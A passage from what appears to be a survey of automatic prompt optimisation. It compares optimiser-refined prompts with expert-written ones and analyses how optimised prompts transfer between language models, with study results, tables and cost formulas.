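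This is good evidence that an optimiser can beat a skilled prompt engineer on a given score, but it is one case. DSPy also used a different version of GPT-4 from the one the engineer had settled on, which may account for some of the difference. The survey presents the exercise as an illustration, not an experiment. It concludes that automation combined with manual revision worked best, apparently because one of the two DSPy prompts had been slightly edited by hand.

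The engineer's prompt also told the model to label a post as entrapment only if the writer explicitly said they felt trapped. This reduced false alarms, but clinical experts who read the posts found that people often express entrapment indirectly. The engineer knew a great deal about prompting but little about the condition, so the comparison doesn't show how well a clinician's prompt would have done.

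### Good fixed prompts and small training sets

The optimisers did much worse in the July 2026 study *MAGE*, where GEPA's refined prompts scored far below the seed prompt. *MAGE* also tested fixed, unoptimised prompts. It used GPT-4o-mini as the generator, with 30 training and 50 test questions from a set of difficult arithmetic problems.

| Prompt | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Seed prompt | 62.4% |
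| General request to reason step by step | 68.0% |
| Structured prompt for mathematics | 70.0% |
| After refinement with GEPA | 34.0% |
| After refinement with MAGE | 46.4% |
| DSPy's step-by-step template, before the search | 71.1% |
| The same template after a search with MIPROv2 | 68.9% |

Both fixed prompts beat every reflective optimiser, including a variant of MAGE with more candidates per round, which averaged 55.6% over three runs. MIPROv2 started from a good template and did not improve it. The loss of 2.2 points is well within the standard deviation between runs, which was more than 8 points.

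The paper attributes GEPA's collapse to overfitting, but its own figures fit this poorly. An overfitted prompt should do much better on the training questions than on the test questions. In the one run with published training scores, GEPA's prompt scored only 40.0% on the training questions, not far above its test average of 34.0%. Oddly, the seed prompt scored much lower in training (33.3%) than on the test (62.4%). A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few questions. Perhaps the training questions were much harder, or the loop scored answers more strictly than the final test did. If the refined prompts were scored more strictly than the fixed ones, the comparison between them isn't fair.

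The collapse also didn't recur elsewhere. On a set of logic puzzles, all the optimisers finished between 79% and 83%, with the seed prompt at about 79%. On arithmetic with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, GEPA averaged 71.1% and MAGE 76.6%, up from about 70%. The study is therefore weak evidence that refinement with 30 examples does harm. Its advice to try a good fixed prompt before a search still makes sense, because doing so takes very little work.

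People can put labelled examples in the prompt instead of using them to search for a better one. In October 2026, Krazius and colleagues compared both approaches on six datasets, with GPT-4o-mini in every role. The refinement loop scored slightly lower on average than the plain prompt. Adding 200 fixed examples to the plain prompt raised the average from 74.5% to 77.8%. Adding only the five most similar examples for each question, from a pool of 300, raised it to 78.3%.

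The loop scored highest on one dataset, about social situations, by half a point. On elementary mathematics, with 300 examples available to each method, it scored 53.0% and the similar examples scored 66.0%, a difference of 26 questions out of 200. Krazius and colleagues found no significant differences, but they only tested the best configuration on each dataset against those in second place. They therefore tested the loop against the similar examples only on the social dataset, not on mathematics, where the gap was much larger.

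The set-up probably limited the loop's gains. The plain prompts already specified the answer format exactly, so the loop had nothing to gain by discovering it. They also asked for the answer alone, and the rewriter had to preserve that format, which left little room for step-by-step reasoning. The loop also ran for only three rounds. Still, many real prompts have to produce only a label, and for them a few well-chosen examples may be a better use of the data than a search. Retrieving five examples is usually cheaper than including two hundred fixed ones, which would make every request much longer.

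### Prompts from law, medicine and education

Few studies compare a prompt written by domain specialists with one produced by an optimiser on the same data. Most make only part of this comparison.

A study from law comes fairly close to comparing an optimised prompt with an expert's. LEXam is a benchmark of questions from Swiss law exams, and its standard prompt imitates the way law students approach them. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used ProTeGi to refine this prompt for four models. The study used 60 questions to find errors, 240 to choose between prompts, and 2,541 to test the winners. Two AI judges, one lenient and one strict, scored the answers with a grading prompt that legal experts had refined.

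The refined prompts scored higher than LEXam's prompt for every model and with both judges, by 2.8 to 6.7 points. Prompts refined with one judge's feedback also scored higher with the other judge, by 1.0 to 12.1 points, so refinement had not merely fitted the prompts to one judge. LEXam's official scoring uses three judges and takes the lowest of their scores. When the prompt for one of the models was refined with these three judges, the gain was only 0.8 points, with a standard error of about half a point on each score.

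Some of the refined prompts contained bad legal advice. When refined with the strict judge's feedback, they gained invented terminology and a supposed case-solving framework that lawyers don't use. One told the model to treat certain tax rules as "unambiguous tax anchors" for general partnerships, which presumably came from a particular training question. A lawyer would probably have deleted that instruction on a first reading, but the prompt still scored 2.8 points higher than LEXam's.

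In medicine, one hand-written instruction helped more than automatic optimisation. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studied AI judges that check AI-written clinical notes and tend to overlook missing information. An explicit instruction to report omissions raised the share they caught from 13.1% to 25.6%, with no increase in false alarms. When the optimiser GEPA rewrote two other judge prompts, one caught 22 of 131 omissions instead of 21, and the other 11 instead of 17. The hand-written and automatic changes started from different prompts, so the comparison isn't strict. The result still fits the general pattern, because the person who wrote the instruction already knew what was missing from the prompt, while the optimiser had to discover it from errors.

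In essay marking, by contrast, automatically refined rubrics matched or beat detailed rubrics written by people, even when the starting rubric was simple. Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, had models revise a scoring rubric after comparing their own marks and reasons with those of human examiners. They measured agreement using quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements most and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Refinement raised kappa by up to 0.19 on one collection of essays and 0.47 on another.

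This is probably because examiners learn part of the standard from training and from discussing sample essays, and the written rubric doesn't record that part. The loop could infer some of it from the marks. A person revising the rubric with the same essays and marks might have done so too, so the comparison shows that the optimised prompt beat the existing rubric, but not that it would beat one an expert wrote with that material.

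Experts can put far more work into a prompt than most baselines suggest. In *Automated risk scoring for venous thromboembolism using large language models*, 19 senior clinicians from across China reviewed every version of the prompts for scoring patients' risk of blood clots. The prompts were revised after each of three rounds of review, and an independent senior expert settled any remaining disagreements. The researchers then revised the prompts again to address errors on development data. Beating a prompt like this would be much stronger evidence for an optimiser than beating a line from a dataset's documentation.

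*Geist in the Machine* (2026), a study of AI tutoring, uses the fourth kind of baseline, an expert's prompt as the seed. An optimiser started from either a basic prompt or one based on a theory of teaching that treats the learner as an independent person. The theory-based prompt started out better and gained more from the search. The edits that helped the basic prompt were mostly practical rules, such as sending a stuck student back to the nearest prerequisite instead of repeating the lecture. Such rules are compatible with a general approach to teaching, which may be why the benefits of the expert's work and the search combined.

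### Designing a fair comparison

A fair comparison needs three arms besides the seed prompt. In one, an expert writes and revises a prompt by hand. In another, an optimiser starts from the one-line seed. In the last, the optimiser starts from the expert's prompt and the expert edits the result. If S is a prompt's score on the test set, the useful quantities are

advantage of the optimiser = S(optimiser alone) − S(expert alone)

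value added by the search = S(both) − S(expert alone)

value added by the expert = S(both) − S(optimiser alone)

Most papers report only the optimiser's gain over the seed prompt, S(optimiser alone) − S(seed). This isn't enough to calculate how the optimised prompt compares with an expert's, or how much the optimiser would improve the expert's prompt. An optimiser can improve an expert's prompt even if the prompt it produces alone scores lower than the expert's, in which case a team should use both.

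The arms should also have these things in common:

- The same labelled examples for development, and the same unseen test set.
- The same generator, limit on reply length and software for reading the answers.
- The same freedom to put worked examples in the prompt.
- The same number of rollouts. The engineer in *The Prompt Report* would have used about 5,700 if every one of the 47 steps had covered all 121 development posts, and 16 passes over those posts would take DSPy about 1,900.

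Money is harder to equalise, so it is better to measure it. The total cost of a prompt is

cost = hours × hourly rate + price of the search + number of uses × price per use

At $60 an hour, 20 hours of an engineer's time cost $1,200, while a GEPA search in Chen's audit cost about $11. But someone also has to build the critic, check its scores and read the final prompt, and with a complicated critic this could easily take longer than writing a prompt by hand. Labelling costs the same in every arm of the comparison if all of them use the same examples, but an expert can often start with far fewer.

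Results vary between experts and between searches, so a study needs several of each. Across five runs, MAGE's scores had a standard deviation of 7.3 points. If experts vary by as much, the difference between one expert's score and one search's has a standard error of about 10 points. With five of each, the standard error of the difference between their mean scores is still 4.6 points. A single comparison can therefore show that an optimiser can beat an expert, but not that it usually will.

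### Where each side has the advantage

An optimised prompt is most likely to beat an expert's when there are a hundred or more reliable labels, the score measures what people want, and the labels follow unwritten conventions. The essay marks and the disease names were both such cases. An optimiser also has the advantage when a team needs prompts for dozens of similar tasks and can reuse the same critic, since an expert would have to start again each time.

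An expert is more likely to write the better prompt when examples are scarce, or when the important errors are too rare to show up in a small sample. An expert can also do better when the prompt's main fault is an obvious omission, as with the clinical notes. These are inferences from a handful of studies with different designs, none of which varied these conditions systematically.

Combining expert writing with automatic optimisation is often the safest choice, and it doesn't require a full refinement loop. *clickBrick prompt engineering* splits psychiatrists' prompts into parts, such as a professional role, a definition of the symptom, labelled examples and a request for step-by-step reasoning, and uses software to test the combinations. Four optional parts give only 16 versions, so a team can test them all. Specialists wrote every sentence in the winning prompt, so the software can't introduce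 invented terminology.

### What the expert knows that the score leaves out

Experts also help decide what the score should be. F1 gives equal weight to missed cases and false alarms, but missing a person at risk of suicide is much worse than flagging a post unnecessarily. In the entrapment study, another of the engineer's prompts, with 20 examples instead of ten, found 94% of the entrapment cases in the development posts, compared with 86% for the prompt with the highest F1. It also raised more false alarms, so its F1 was lower (0.49 against 0.53), and an optimiser set to maximise F1 would reject it. The published figures imply that it was the better prompt if a missed case does more than about six times as much harm as a false alarm. Only someone who knows how a clinic would use the results can judge whether it does.

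Specialists can also find faults in the labels. In *CoTAL* (2025), a method for scoring school assessments, people first mark students' answers separately, then discuss them until they agree on the marks. They add the answers they had disagreed on to the prompt as examples, with reasoning, and clarify the rubric when errors on the validation set show it is ambiguous. A refinement loop that treats the original marks as correct would instead tune the prompt to reproduce the ambiguity.

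Finally, an expert's prompt is easier to maintain. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* argues that clinical prompts should be stable and auditable. An expert can explain why each rule is there and which ones to change when a guideline changes. With a refined prompt, the only recorded reason for a rule is that the score rose when it was added, so a specialist who takes over the prompt has to work out which rules still make sense.

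## Testing an optimised prompt on other models

A refinement loop keeps a rule because it raised one model's score. The same rule may have no effect on another model's score, or may lower it. Teams change models often, so researchers have begun to test optimised prompts on models that were not used in the search.

### The transfer matrix

A transfer matrix is a table of test scores. Each row gives the scores of the prompt optimised on one source model, and each column gives the scores of one recipient, a model that uses the prompts. The diagonal contains the scores of native prompts, which are run on the model they were optimised on. An extra row gives each recipient's score with the seed prompt, before any refinement.

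Suppose the company with the support tickets refines its prompt once on model A and once on model B, then tests both prompts on both models. The scores are invented.

| Prompt | Used on model A | Used on model B |
|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | 70% | 76% |
| Optimised on A | 82% (native) | 79% |
| Optimised on B | 74% | 85% (native) |

If S(M, p) is the test score of model M with prompt p, two quantities describe how A's prompt does on B:

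transfer gain = S(B, A's prompt) − S(B, seed prompt) = 79 − 76 = 3

target regret = S(B, B's prompt) − S(B, A's prompt) = 85 − 79 = 6

A's prompt helps B, but B still does clearly better with its native prompt. The transfer gain and the regret always add up to the native gain, here 9 points, so A's prompt gave B a third of the gain that a new search on B would have achieved. This result would look like a success in a paper that reported only the transfer gain, and like a failure in one that reported only the regret.

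Scores should be compared down a column, where different prompts are tested on the same model. The prompt optimised for A scores 82% on A and 79% on B, but that difference along the row also depends on how good the two models are at the task.

Target regret is negative when the transferred prompt beats the native one. Researchers tend to overestimate it if they choose each native prompt by its score on the same examples they use to fill the matrix, because a prompt chosen this way may have scored well partly by luck, which mostly inflates the scores on the diagonal. At least three of the studies below have this weakness to some degree.

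### Chess puzzles on eight models

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* gives a model a chess position as text, with a list of the legal moves, and asks for the best move. The 1,118 puzzles come from the website Lichess, and half are used for the search and half for the test. Each puzzle takes one to five moves, and the model gets credit only if it finds all of them. A program compares the answers with the known solution and counts a reply in the wrong format as an error.

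All the searches started from the same sentence, "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solves 55% of the puzzles, rewrote the prompts. Of the six optimisers, GEPA and COPRO mainly change the instructions, BootstrapFewShot and BootstrapRandomSearch only add solved examples, and MIPROv2 and SIMBA can do both. Each optimiser ran three times on each of eight models, except SIMBA, which could not run on one of the models.

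The table shows the average accuracy of each model with the seed prompt and with its best optimiser.

| Model | Seed prompt | Best optimiser | Gain | Any optimiser significantly better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8% | 5.9% (SIMBA) | 0.1 | No |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3% | 9.3% (GEPA) | 2.0 | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5% | 10.4% (GEPA) | 2.0 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6% | 12.3% (GEPA) | 0.7 | No |
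| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5% | 16.3% (GEPA) | 1.8 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 33.9% (SIMBA) | 7.6 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | none above the seed | – | No |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9% | 32.7% (SIMBA) | 0.8 | No |

Half of the models therefore had no significant gain even from prompts optimised for them. In 21 of the 141 runs, the optimiser returned the seed prompt unchanged. Refinement also lowered accuracy in some cases. The examples BootstrapFewShot chose for GPT-5.6 Luna reduced its accuracy by 8.5 points, more than the largest gain in the table.

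The significance tests are lenient because they aren't corrected for the number of comparisons. Of the 43 combinations of model and optimiser that changed the prompt, 14 passed, and only about two would be expected to pass by chance, so most of the gains are probably real. But the tests only measure how much results vary between runs on the same 559 puzzles, not how much they would vary with a different set of puzzles.

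For the transfer matrix, the researchers took the prompt with the highest test score from each of seven models and ran each prompt three times on all eight models. They took no prompt from the eighth, GPT-5.6 Luna, because its best prompt was the seed. Across the 49 pairs of different models, average accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

The prompt from Jev 1.13, the second-weakest model in the table, improved all seven other models by 0.2 to 3.1 points, though the smallest gain amounts to one puzzle. With this prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 17.6%, compared with 16.3% for its own best optimiser, so the target regret for this pair was negative. The prompt from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had the largest native gain but lowered the scores of five of the seven other models.

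Four recipients improved significantly with at least one prompt from another model: Qwen3.8 27B, Jev, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku's result is weaker evidence than the others because Haiku gave identical answers in every run, so any difference counted as significant.

The native results suggest why Flash Lite's prompt transferred poorly. The four optimisers that can add solved examples raised Flash Lite's accuracy by 6.1 to 7.6 points, while GEPA raised it by only 0.7 and COPRO by 2.8. So the prompt tested on the other models almost certainly came from one of those four. SIMBA's prompts for Flash Lite consist mostly of examples, and one is just the seed sentence followed by three solved positions. But examples don't help every model. The ones BootstrapFewShot chose lowered the average accuracy of four of the other seven models, even though it chose them separately for each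 model.

One possible reason is that the examples show moves without any reasoning. This might lead GPT-5.6 Luna, which writes about 1,500 tokens per move, and Muse Spark, which writes more than 8,000, to reason less. Flash Lite answers in about 14 tokens, so it has no reasoning to shorten. The study did not test this explanation.

Jev is an unusual model that picks one of the legal moves and writes no text, so it can't make a formatting error or an illegal move. All the feedback during its searches therefore concerned bad chess moves, which may have kept its prompt free of advice about one model's formatting habits. The other models didn't need the output format in the prompt because the benchmark's software adds it to every request separately. This explanation fits the result, but it rests on a single source model.

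The researchers also tested the optimised puzzle prompts in games against the chess program Stockfish. Flash Lite, DeepSeek and Qwen each played up to ten moves from ten starting positions, three times per position. The average quality of their moves did not improve significantly. With the optimised prompts, DeepSeek lost by checkmate in 6 of 30 games instead of 9, and Qwen in 9 instead of 14, but these differences are small for so few games. A prompt that helps with one task may therefore do little for a closely related one, even on the same model.

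### A small average loss on eleven models

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether researchers can explain a closed model by studying an open one. As a side experiment, they ran GEPA separately on eleven models: four from the Qwen 2.5 family, four Llama models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They then tested each optimised prompt on all eleven models.

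The test used 400 questions from the third and hardest round of ANLI, where a model reads two short texts and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Across the 110 pairs of different models, transferred prompts lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 points. Most pairs showed little change or a loss. A prompt moved from one model to another could raise accuracy even when a prompt moved the other way lowered it.

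On average, 90.4% of a recipient's answers stayed the same when it received another model's prompt. With about one answer in ten changing, the formula for paired differences gives a standard error of up to about 1.5 points for one pair. This is as large as the average loss, so the result for any single pair is limited evidence. The average over 110 pairs is more reliable, though all the pairs share the same 400 questions.

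In the same experiment, Chlenski and colleagues gave every model ten varied prompts from one GEPA search on GPT-4.1. For each question, they measured how far each new prompt shifted a model's preference between the possible answers. On average, the shift in one model explained only about 9% of the variation in another model's shift. The new prompts made the models' answers more alike overall, but the same prompt shifted different models on different questions. If this is typical, an optimised prompt will often fix different errors on other models than on the model it was optimised for.

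Chlenski and colleagues also tested whether a source model's prompt makes the recipient answer more like the source. For each question, they measured the gap between the two models' original preferences and the recipient's shift in preference under the new prompt. They then correlated the gaps with the shifts. The average correlation was 0.71 for Qwen 2.5 14B and −0.09 for the 8B Llama model. This result is harder to trust than the earlier ones because both quantities subtract the recipient's original preference, so they tend to rise and fall together anyway. A prompt that only made the recipient less confident would produce a positive correlation with almost any source.

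### Grammar correction and opposite habits

The largest failure comes from a study of grammar correction. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) wanted models to correct learners' English with as few changes as possible. They measured success with F0.5, which combines precision (the share of the model's edits that are right) with recall (the share of errors that the model corrects) and gives precision more weight.

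The seed prompt already contained an instruction to make minimal edits, a list of 25 error types and eight corrected examples. Claude Opus 4.6 then studied the remaining errors and proposed one change at a time, with occasional guidance from a researcher. The search kept a change only if it raised the overall score and had the predicted effect on the error type it targeted. It tried about a hundred candidates for each of four models and produced a separate prompt for each model.

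| Prompt | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | 50.74 | 55.80 | 57.56 | 55.23 |
| Optimised on Qwen3-8B | 52.28 (native) | 54.92 | 58.52 | 56.66 |
| Optimised on GPT-4.1-mini | 42.24 | 57.40 (native) | 58.04 | 58.17 |
| Optimised on Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.52 | 56.97 | 59.47 (native) | 58.22 |
| Optimised on Gemini 3 Flash | 23.64 | 54.13 | 58.36 | 59.04 (native) |

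Every model scored highest with the prompt optimised for it. Claude and Gemini also scored higher with every other model's prompt than with the seed prompt. Gemini gained 3.0 points with Claude's prompt, compared with 3.8 with its own. Qwen3-8B scored lower with all three transferred prompts than with the seed prompt, and Gemini's prompt reduced its score by more than half.

Precision and recall show what went wrong. With the seed prompt, Gemini corrected 53% of the errors, but it edited too freely and only 56% of its edits were right. Its optimised prompt therefore restricted its edits with a plain list of what to fix and what to leave alone, a short list of permitted punctuation changes, and an example that needed no correction. Gemini's recall fell to 42% and its precision rose to 65%, which raised its F0.5 score because F0.5 gives precision more weight than recall.

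Qwen, by contrast, corrected only 30% of the errors with the seed prompt and 7% with Gemini's prompt. Its precision hardly changed, at 61%, so the drop in recall brought no benefit. Gemini's prompt lowered recall on all four models. Whether this helped depended on how each model performed with the seed prompt and how much Gemini's prompt changed its behaviour.

Batch size may also account for some of Qwen's loss with each transferred prompt. Karpo and Chernodub put several sentences into each request, and they ran Qwen with five at a time under the seed and native prompts but 15 under the transferred ones. Larger batches make Qwen edit less. In a separate experiment with the seed prompt, it left 44% of sentences untouched when it received them one at a time and 81% when it received 120 at once. Batch size can't explain why Gemini's prompt did so much worse than the other two transferred prompts,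 since all three ran with 15 sentences per request.

Each score also comes from a single run on the same 4,384 sentences that Karpo and Chernodub used to choose the prompts, so the diagonal is probably a little too high. On the held-out test set from the same source, the native gain fell from 1.9 to 1.1 points for Claude and from 1.5 to 1.2 for Qwen. On an older set of essays, the native prompts of Claude and GPT-4.1-mini scored slightly below the seed prompt. Claude's regret of about one point could therefore be mostly luck, but Qwen's regret of 7 to 29 points is too large to be mostly luck.

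### A large gain and a larger regret

Few papers report all three scores needed to calculate both the transfer gain and the regret. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) do so for one pair of models in *No Loss, No Gain*. Their optimiser, GRACE, shows the rewriter successes as well as failures, and shortens the prompt whenever five new versions in a row fail to improve it. They optimised prompts for five reasoning tasks on DeepSeek-V3 and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1. They also ran GRACE directly on GPT-4.1.

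| Task, with GPT-4.1 | Seed prompt | DeepSeek's prompt | Native prompt | Transfer gain | Target regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes | 43.0 | 52.0 | 94.5 | 9.0 | 42.5 |
| Translation errors | 72.9 | 80.7 | 85.0 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| Sarcasm | 93.7 | 93.7 | 95.8 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Film recommendation | 75.0 | 92.1 | 97.1 | 17.1 | 5.0 |
| Reasoning about knowledge and belief | 87.0 | 82.5 | 96.5 | −4.5 | 14.0 |
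| Average | 74.3 | 80.2 | 93.8 | 5.9 | 13.6 |

On average, the transferred prompts kept less than a third of the native gain. The native scores are probably a little too high, because Shi and colleagues tested the prompts with the highest validation scores and reported the best test result. The transferred prompts also raised the average of Llama-3.3-70B from 77.9 to 85.2, although there is no native score for that model. Prompts from PromptAgent, the tree-search method, gained less on both models, with 2.1 points on Llama and 2.4 on GPT-4.1. PromptAgent's average regret on GPT-4.1 was 12.7 points, close to GRACE's, so the problem isn't limited to one optimiser.

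The averages hide large differences between tasks. On film recommendation, DeepSeek's prompt gave GPT-4.1 most of the benefit of its native prompt. On geometric shapes, each model scored about 95% with its native prompt, but GPT-4.1 scored only 52% with DeepSeek's. The test had 200 questions, so the 42.5-point gap can't be due to chance. GPT-4.1 could do the task, but it needed a different prompt. A team that tested only on film recommendation would conclude that the prompts transfer well.

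### Moving the instructions and the layout separately

An optimiser can change both how a prompt presents the input and what it asks for, and these changes may not transfer equally well. In *APO-DD*, Takada, Okatsu and colleagues (2026) tested them separately on group chats with several simultaneous conversations, where the model has to work out which messages belong together.

Takada and colleagues adapted GEPA to optimise either the written instructions or the layout of the chat. To change the layout, the rewriter writes a small program that formats the messages, for instance by grouping them by conversation and listing the participants. They ran the searches on Qwen3.5-9B for four versions of the task, then used the optimised instructions and layouts unchanged on Gemma-4-12B.

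On Qwen, changing the layout helped in all four versions, and the best layout averaged 68.7 across seven measures, compared with 57.5 for the best manual prompt. New instructions helped less reliably. On Gemma, the new instructions beat the seed prompt in all three versions where the search had changed them, but the new layouts scored below the seed in most versions.

This result comes from only one pair of models, with one search for each version and target. It still makes sense that a layout would be harder to transfer than an instruction. An instruction such as "check whether two people have already been talking" applies to the task whichever model reads it, while the easiest layout to read probably depends on how the model was trained.

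### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers summarise a matrix. In the grammar study, seven of the 12 transferred prompts beat the seed prompt, but the average change was −2.7 points because of large losses on Qwen3-8B. Without Qwen as a recipient, the average was +0.9. The chess result of 31 improvements in 49 pairs is a count, and the ANLI result of −1.4 points is an average, so they conflict less than they seem to.

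The table compares five individual transfers. The scores are on different scales, so only the relation between the columns is meaningful.

| Source and recipient | Study | Native gain | Transfer gain | Target regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B to GPT-4.1 Mini | Agrawal and colleagues | 12.2 | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 to GPT-4.1 | Shi and colleagues | 19.5 | 5.9 | 13.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Gemini 3 Flash | Karpo and Chernodub | 3.8 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
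| Gemini 3 Flash to Qwen3-8B | Karpo and Chernodub | 1.5 | −27.1 | 28.6 |
| Jev 1.13 to DeepSeek V4 Pro | *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* | 1.8 | 3.1 | −1.3 |

The choice of seed prompt probably explains part of the variation. A bare seed leaves out facts about the task that any model could use, so almost any competent prompt will beat it. The grammar study's seed already contained the rules and examples, so the main improvements left were adjustments to each model's habits. But a bare seed doesn't guarantee a large transfer gain. The chess seed was a single sentence, and most of the gains were still small, presumably because a few paragraphs of advice can't turn a weak player into a strong one.

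The task affects transfer at least as much as the models do. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the transfer gain ranged from −4.5 to 17.1 points across tasks with the same source and recipient models. Most of the matrices cover a single task, so their averages are weak evidence of how the same models would do on another one.

Qwen3-8B's losses may be due to a small model's poor grasp of instructions, but none of these studies measured how well its models follow instructions. Karpo and Chernodub's results give this explanation some support, since Gemini's prompt lowered Qwen's recall by 23 points and the other three models' recall by 3 to 11, although batch size confounds the comparison. In the chess study, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark had the highest scores with the seed prompt, and neither improved significantly with any other model's prompt, so the results don't show that stronger models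 benefit more. Earlier work cited in that study found that prompts transfer more easily from small models to large ones than the reverse, but Jev's prompt also improved GPT-4o Mini, the only model that scored lower than Jev with the seed prompt.

Prompt length is a weaker explanation for poor transfer. SIMBA's prompts for Flash Lite averaged only 930 characters, yet the prompt from that model transferred badly. Jev's best optimiser wrote prompts of about 3,000 characters, and Jev's prompt helped every recipient. In the grammar study, the prompt for GPT-4.1-mini was shorter than the seed (920 tokens against 1,122) but still lowered Qwen's score by 8.5 points. Long prompts made up of examples lowered several chess scores, but the effect of their length can't be separated from that of their content.

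Most of these results fit the explanation that an optimised prompt mixes two kinds of material. Some of it describes the task, which other models can use. The rest corrects the source model's habits, such as editing too much, or suits the way that model reads its input, and is useless or harmful for a model with different habits. If so, a large gain on the source model is a poor guide to transfer, because either kind of material can produce it.

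This remains an inference, and it doesn't let us predict how much of a given prompt belongs to each kind. Takada and colleagues came closest to testing it when they moved instructions and layout separately. A more direct test would split an optimised prompt into sections, as Melcer and colleagues did with their Web of Lies prompt, and measure each section's effect on the source model and several recipient models.

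## Moving a prompt to a new model

When a team changes models, it can reuse the old prompt, translate it for the new model, search for a new prompt on a cheap model, or repeat the whole search on the new model. Many teams face this choice about once a year. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) report that the models behind their firm's products have been withdrawn by hosting companies roughly every 12 months.

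| Option | Main cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse the old prompt | One test on the new model | Unreadable replies, or a score no better than the seed prompt's |
| Translate it | A few rewrites and tests, or earlier searches on both models | Format errors remain, or the score doesn't rise |
| Search on a cheap model | Usually a few dollars | The cheap model scores near zero, or its gains don't appear on the new model |
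| Search again on the new model | Thousands of runs at the new model's price | The gain disappears on new examples, or the prompt loses rules that mattered |

### Reusing the old prompt

Verint's system answers questions for call-centre staff in about 5.3 million chats a month. It ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which was about to be withdrawn, so Casey and colleagues at Verint tried the existing prompt on 11 possible replacements. They dropped two open models from OpenAI that could not reliably produce the XML format the product needs. Qwen3-32B had a similar problem, but adding examples of correct output to the prompt fixed it. Six of the nine remaining models gave more correct answers than the old system on both test sets, with 90% intervals for the difference entirely above zero.

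The old prompt was good enough for most of the new models, but another might have been better, so Casey and colleagues tested five alternatives on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. They wrote two by hand, took one from Amazon's prompt-rewriting tool, and made two with MIPROv2. None was clearly better than the old prompt on both test sets. The MIPROv2 prompts gained 6.6 and 8.0 points on the company's own questions, partly because the model declined to answer more often, but gained nothing on HotpotQA. The test sets were small, so the comparison could have missed a modest improvement.

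A language model judged the answers, and Casey and colleagues corrected for its mistakes. On the company's questions, the judge accepted 90.5% of the answers that people had marked as right, but also 37.5% of those they had marked as wrong. If a judge accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, then

measured difference = (t − f) × real difference

Here t − f is 0.53, so a real difference of 10 points between two models would appear as about 5. This assumes the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes with both models, which is worth checking when the models write in different styles.

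A company moving many prompts to a new model can rewrite only those that fail. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the software company Tursio does this. The team runs a set of tests on the new model, rewrites the failing prompts, repeats both steps until every test passes, and then checks the whole workload. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and this procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks.

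### Translating the prompt

Translating a prompt means rewording it for a new model without changing the task. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos et al., 2026) divides a prompt into task rules, output structure, and the conventions of a particular model, such as its chat format. The paper's software leaves the task rules unchanged and searches for better versions of the other two parts. It rejects any candidate that produces invalid JSON or breaks a policy, and keeps the last stable prompt if the new one does worse on validation.

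Researchers at Amazon tested this on extracting details such as colour and screen size from product listings. The table gives F1 scores for prompts that used only text.

| New model | Old prompt | Translated prompt | Expert's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Lite | 75.1 | 76.5 | 76.6 |
| Nova Pro | 74.8 | 76.3 | – |
| Nova Premier | 77.5 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.7 | 78.3 | – |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.9 | 77.5 | – |

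The gains are small but fairly reliable, since each score has a margin of error of only about 0.2 points. The study also reports gains of up to 2.9 points, but those prompts included product images, so the gains reflect the extra information as well as the translation. On the two Claude models, the translated text prompts raised F1 by about half a point but tripled the cost per product, from 5.1 to 16.2 cents. The clearest benefit is in labour, which Venkataraman and colleagues put at 60 person-days per model for manual adaptation and two for the automated process. The 60-day figure is presumably a rough estimate, since it is the same for all five models they list.

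A more ambitious approach is to learn the differences between two models once and apply them to many prompts. Wang, Liu and colleagues (a different team from the one behind PromptAgent) propose a way to do this in *PromptBridge* (2025). They use "model drifting" to mean the change in performance when a system's model changes but its prompt stays the same. They measure it by the target regret, which is how far the old prompt falls short of the new model's own best prompt. Their method has three steps.

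1. Choose some practice tasks, and refine a prompt for each task on both the old and the new model.
2. Show GPT-5 these pairs of prompts, and ask it to summarise how the new model's prompts differ from the old model's.
3. For any other task, give GPT-5 the old prompt and the summary, and ask for a version that suits the new model.

The last step needs no examples of the other task. Wang and colleagues learned the mapping from coding tasks and tested it on five other sets of coding problems, with GPT-4o as the old model. The table gives average accuracy, calculated from the published scores. The last column gives the accuracy of prompts refined directly on the new model with the team's own optimiser.

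| New model | Old prompt | GPT-5's general prompt optimiser | PromptBridge | Native prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 63.5 | 62.7 | 69.0 | 69.8 |
| o4-mini | 65.1 | 67.8 | 70.7 | 68.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.2 | 40.6 | 42.6 | – |

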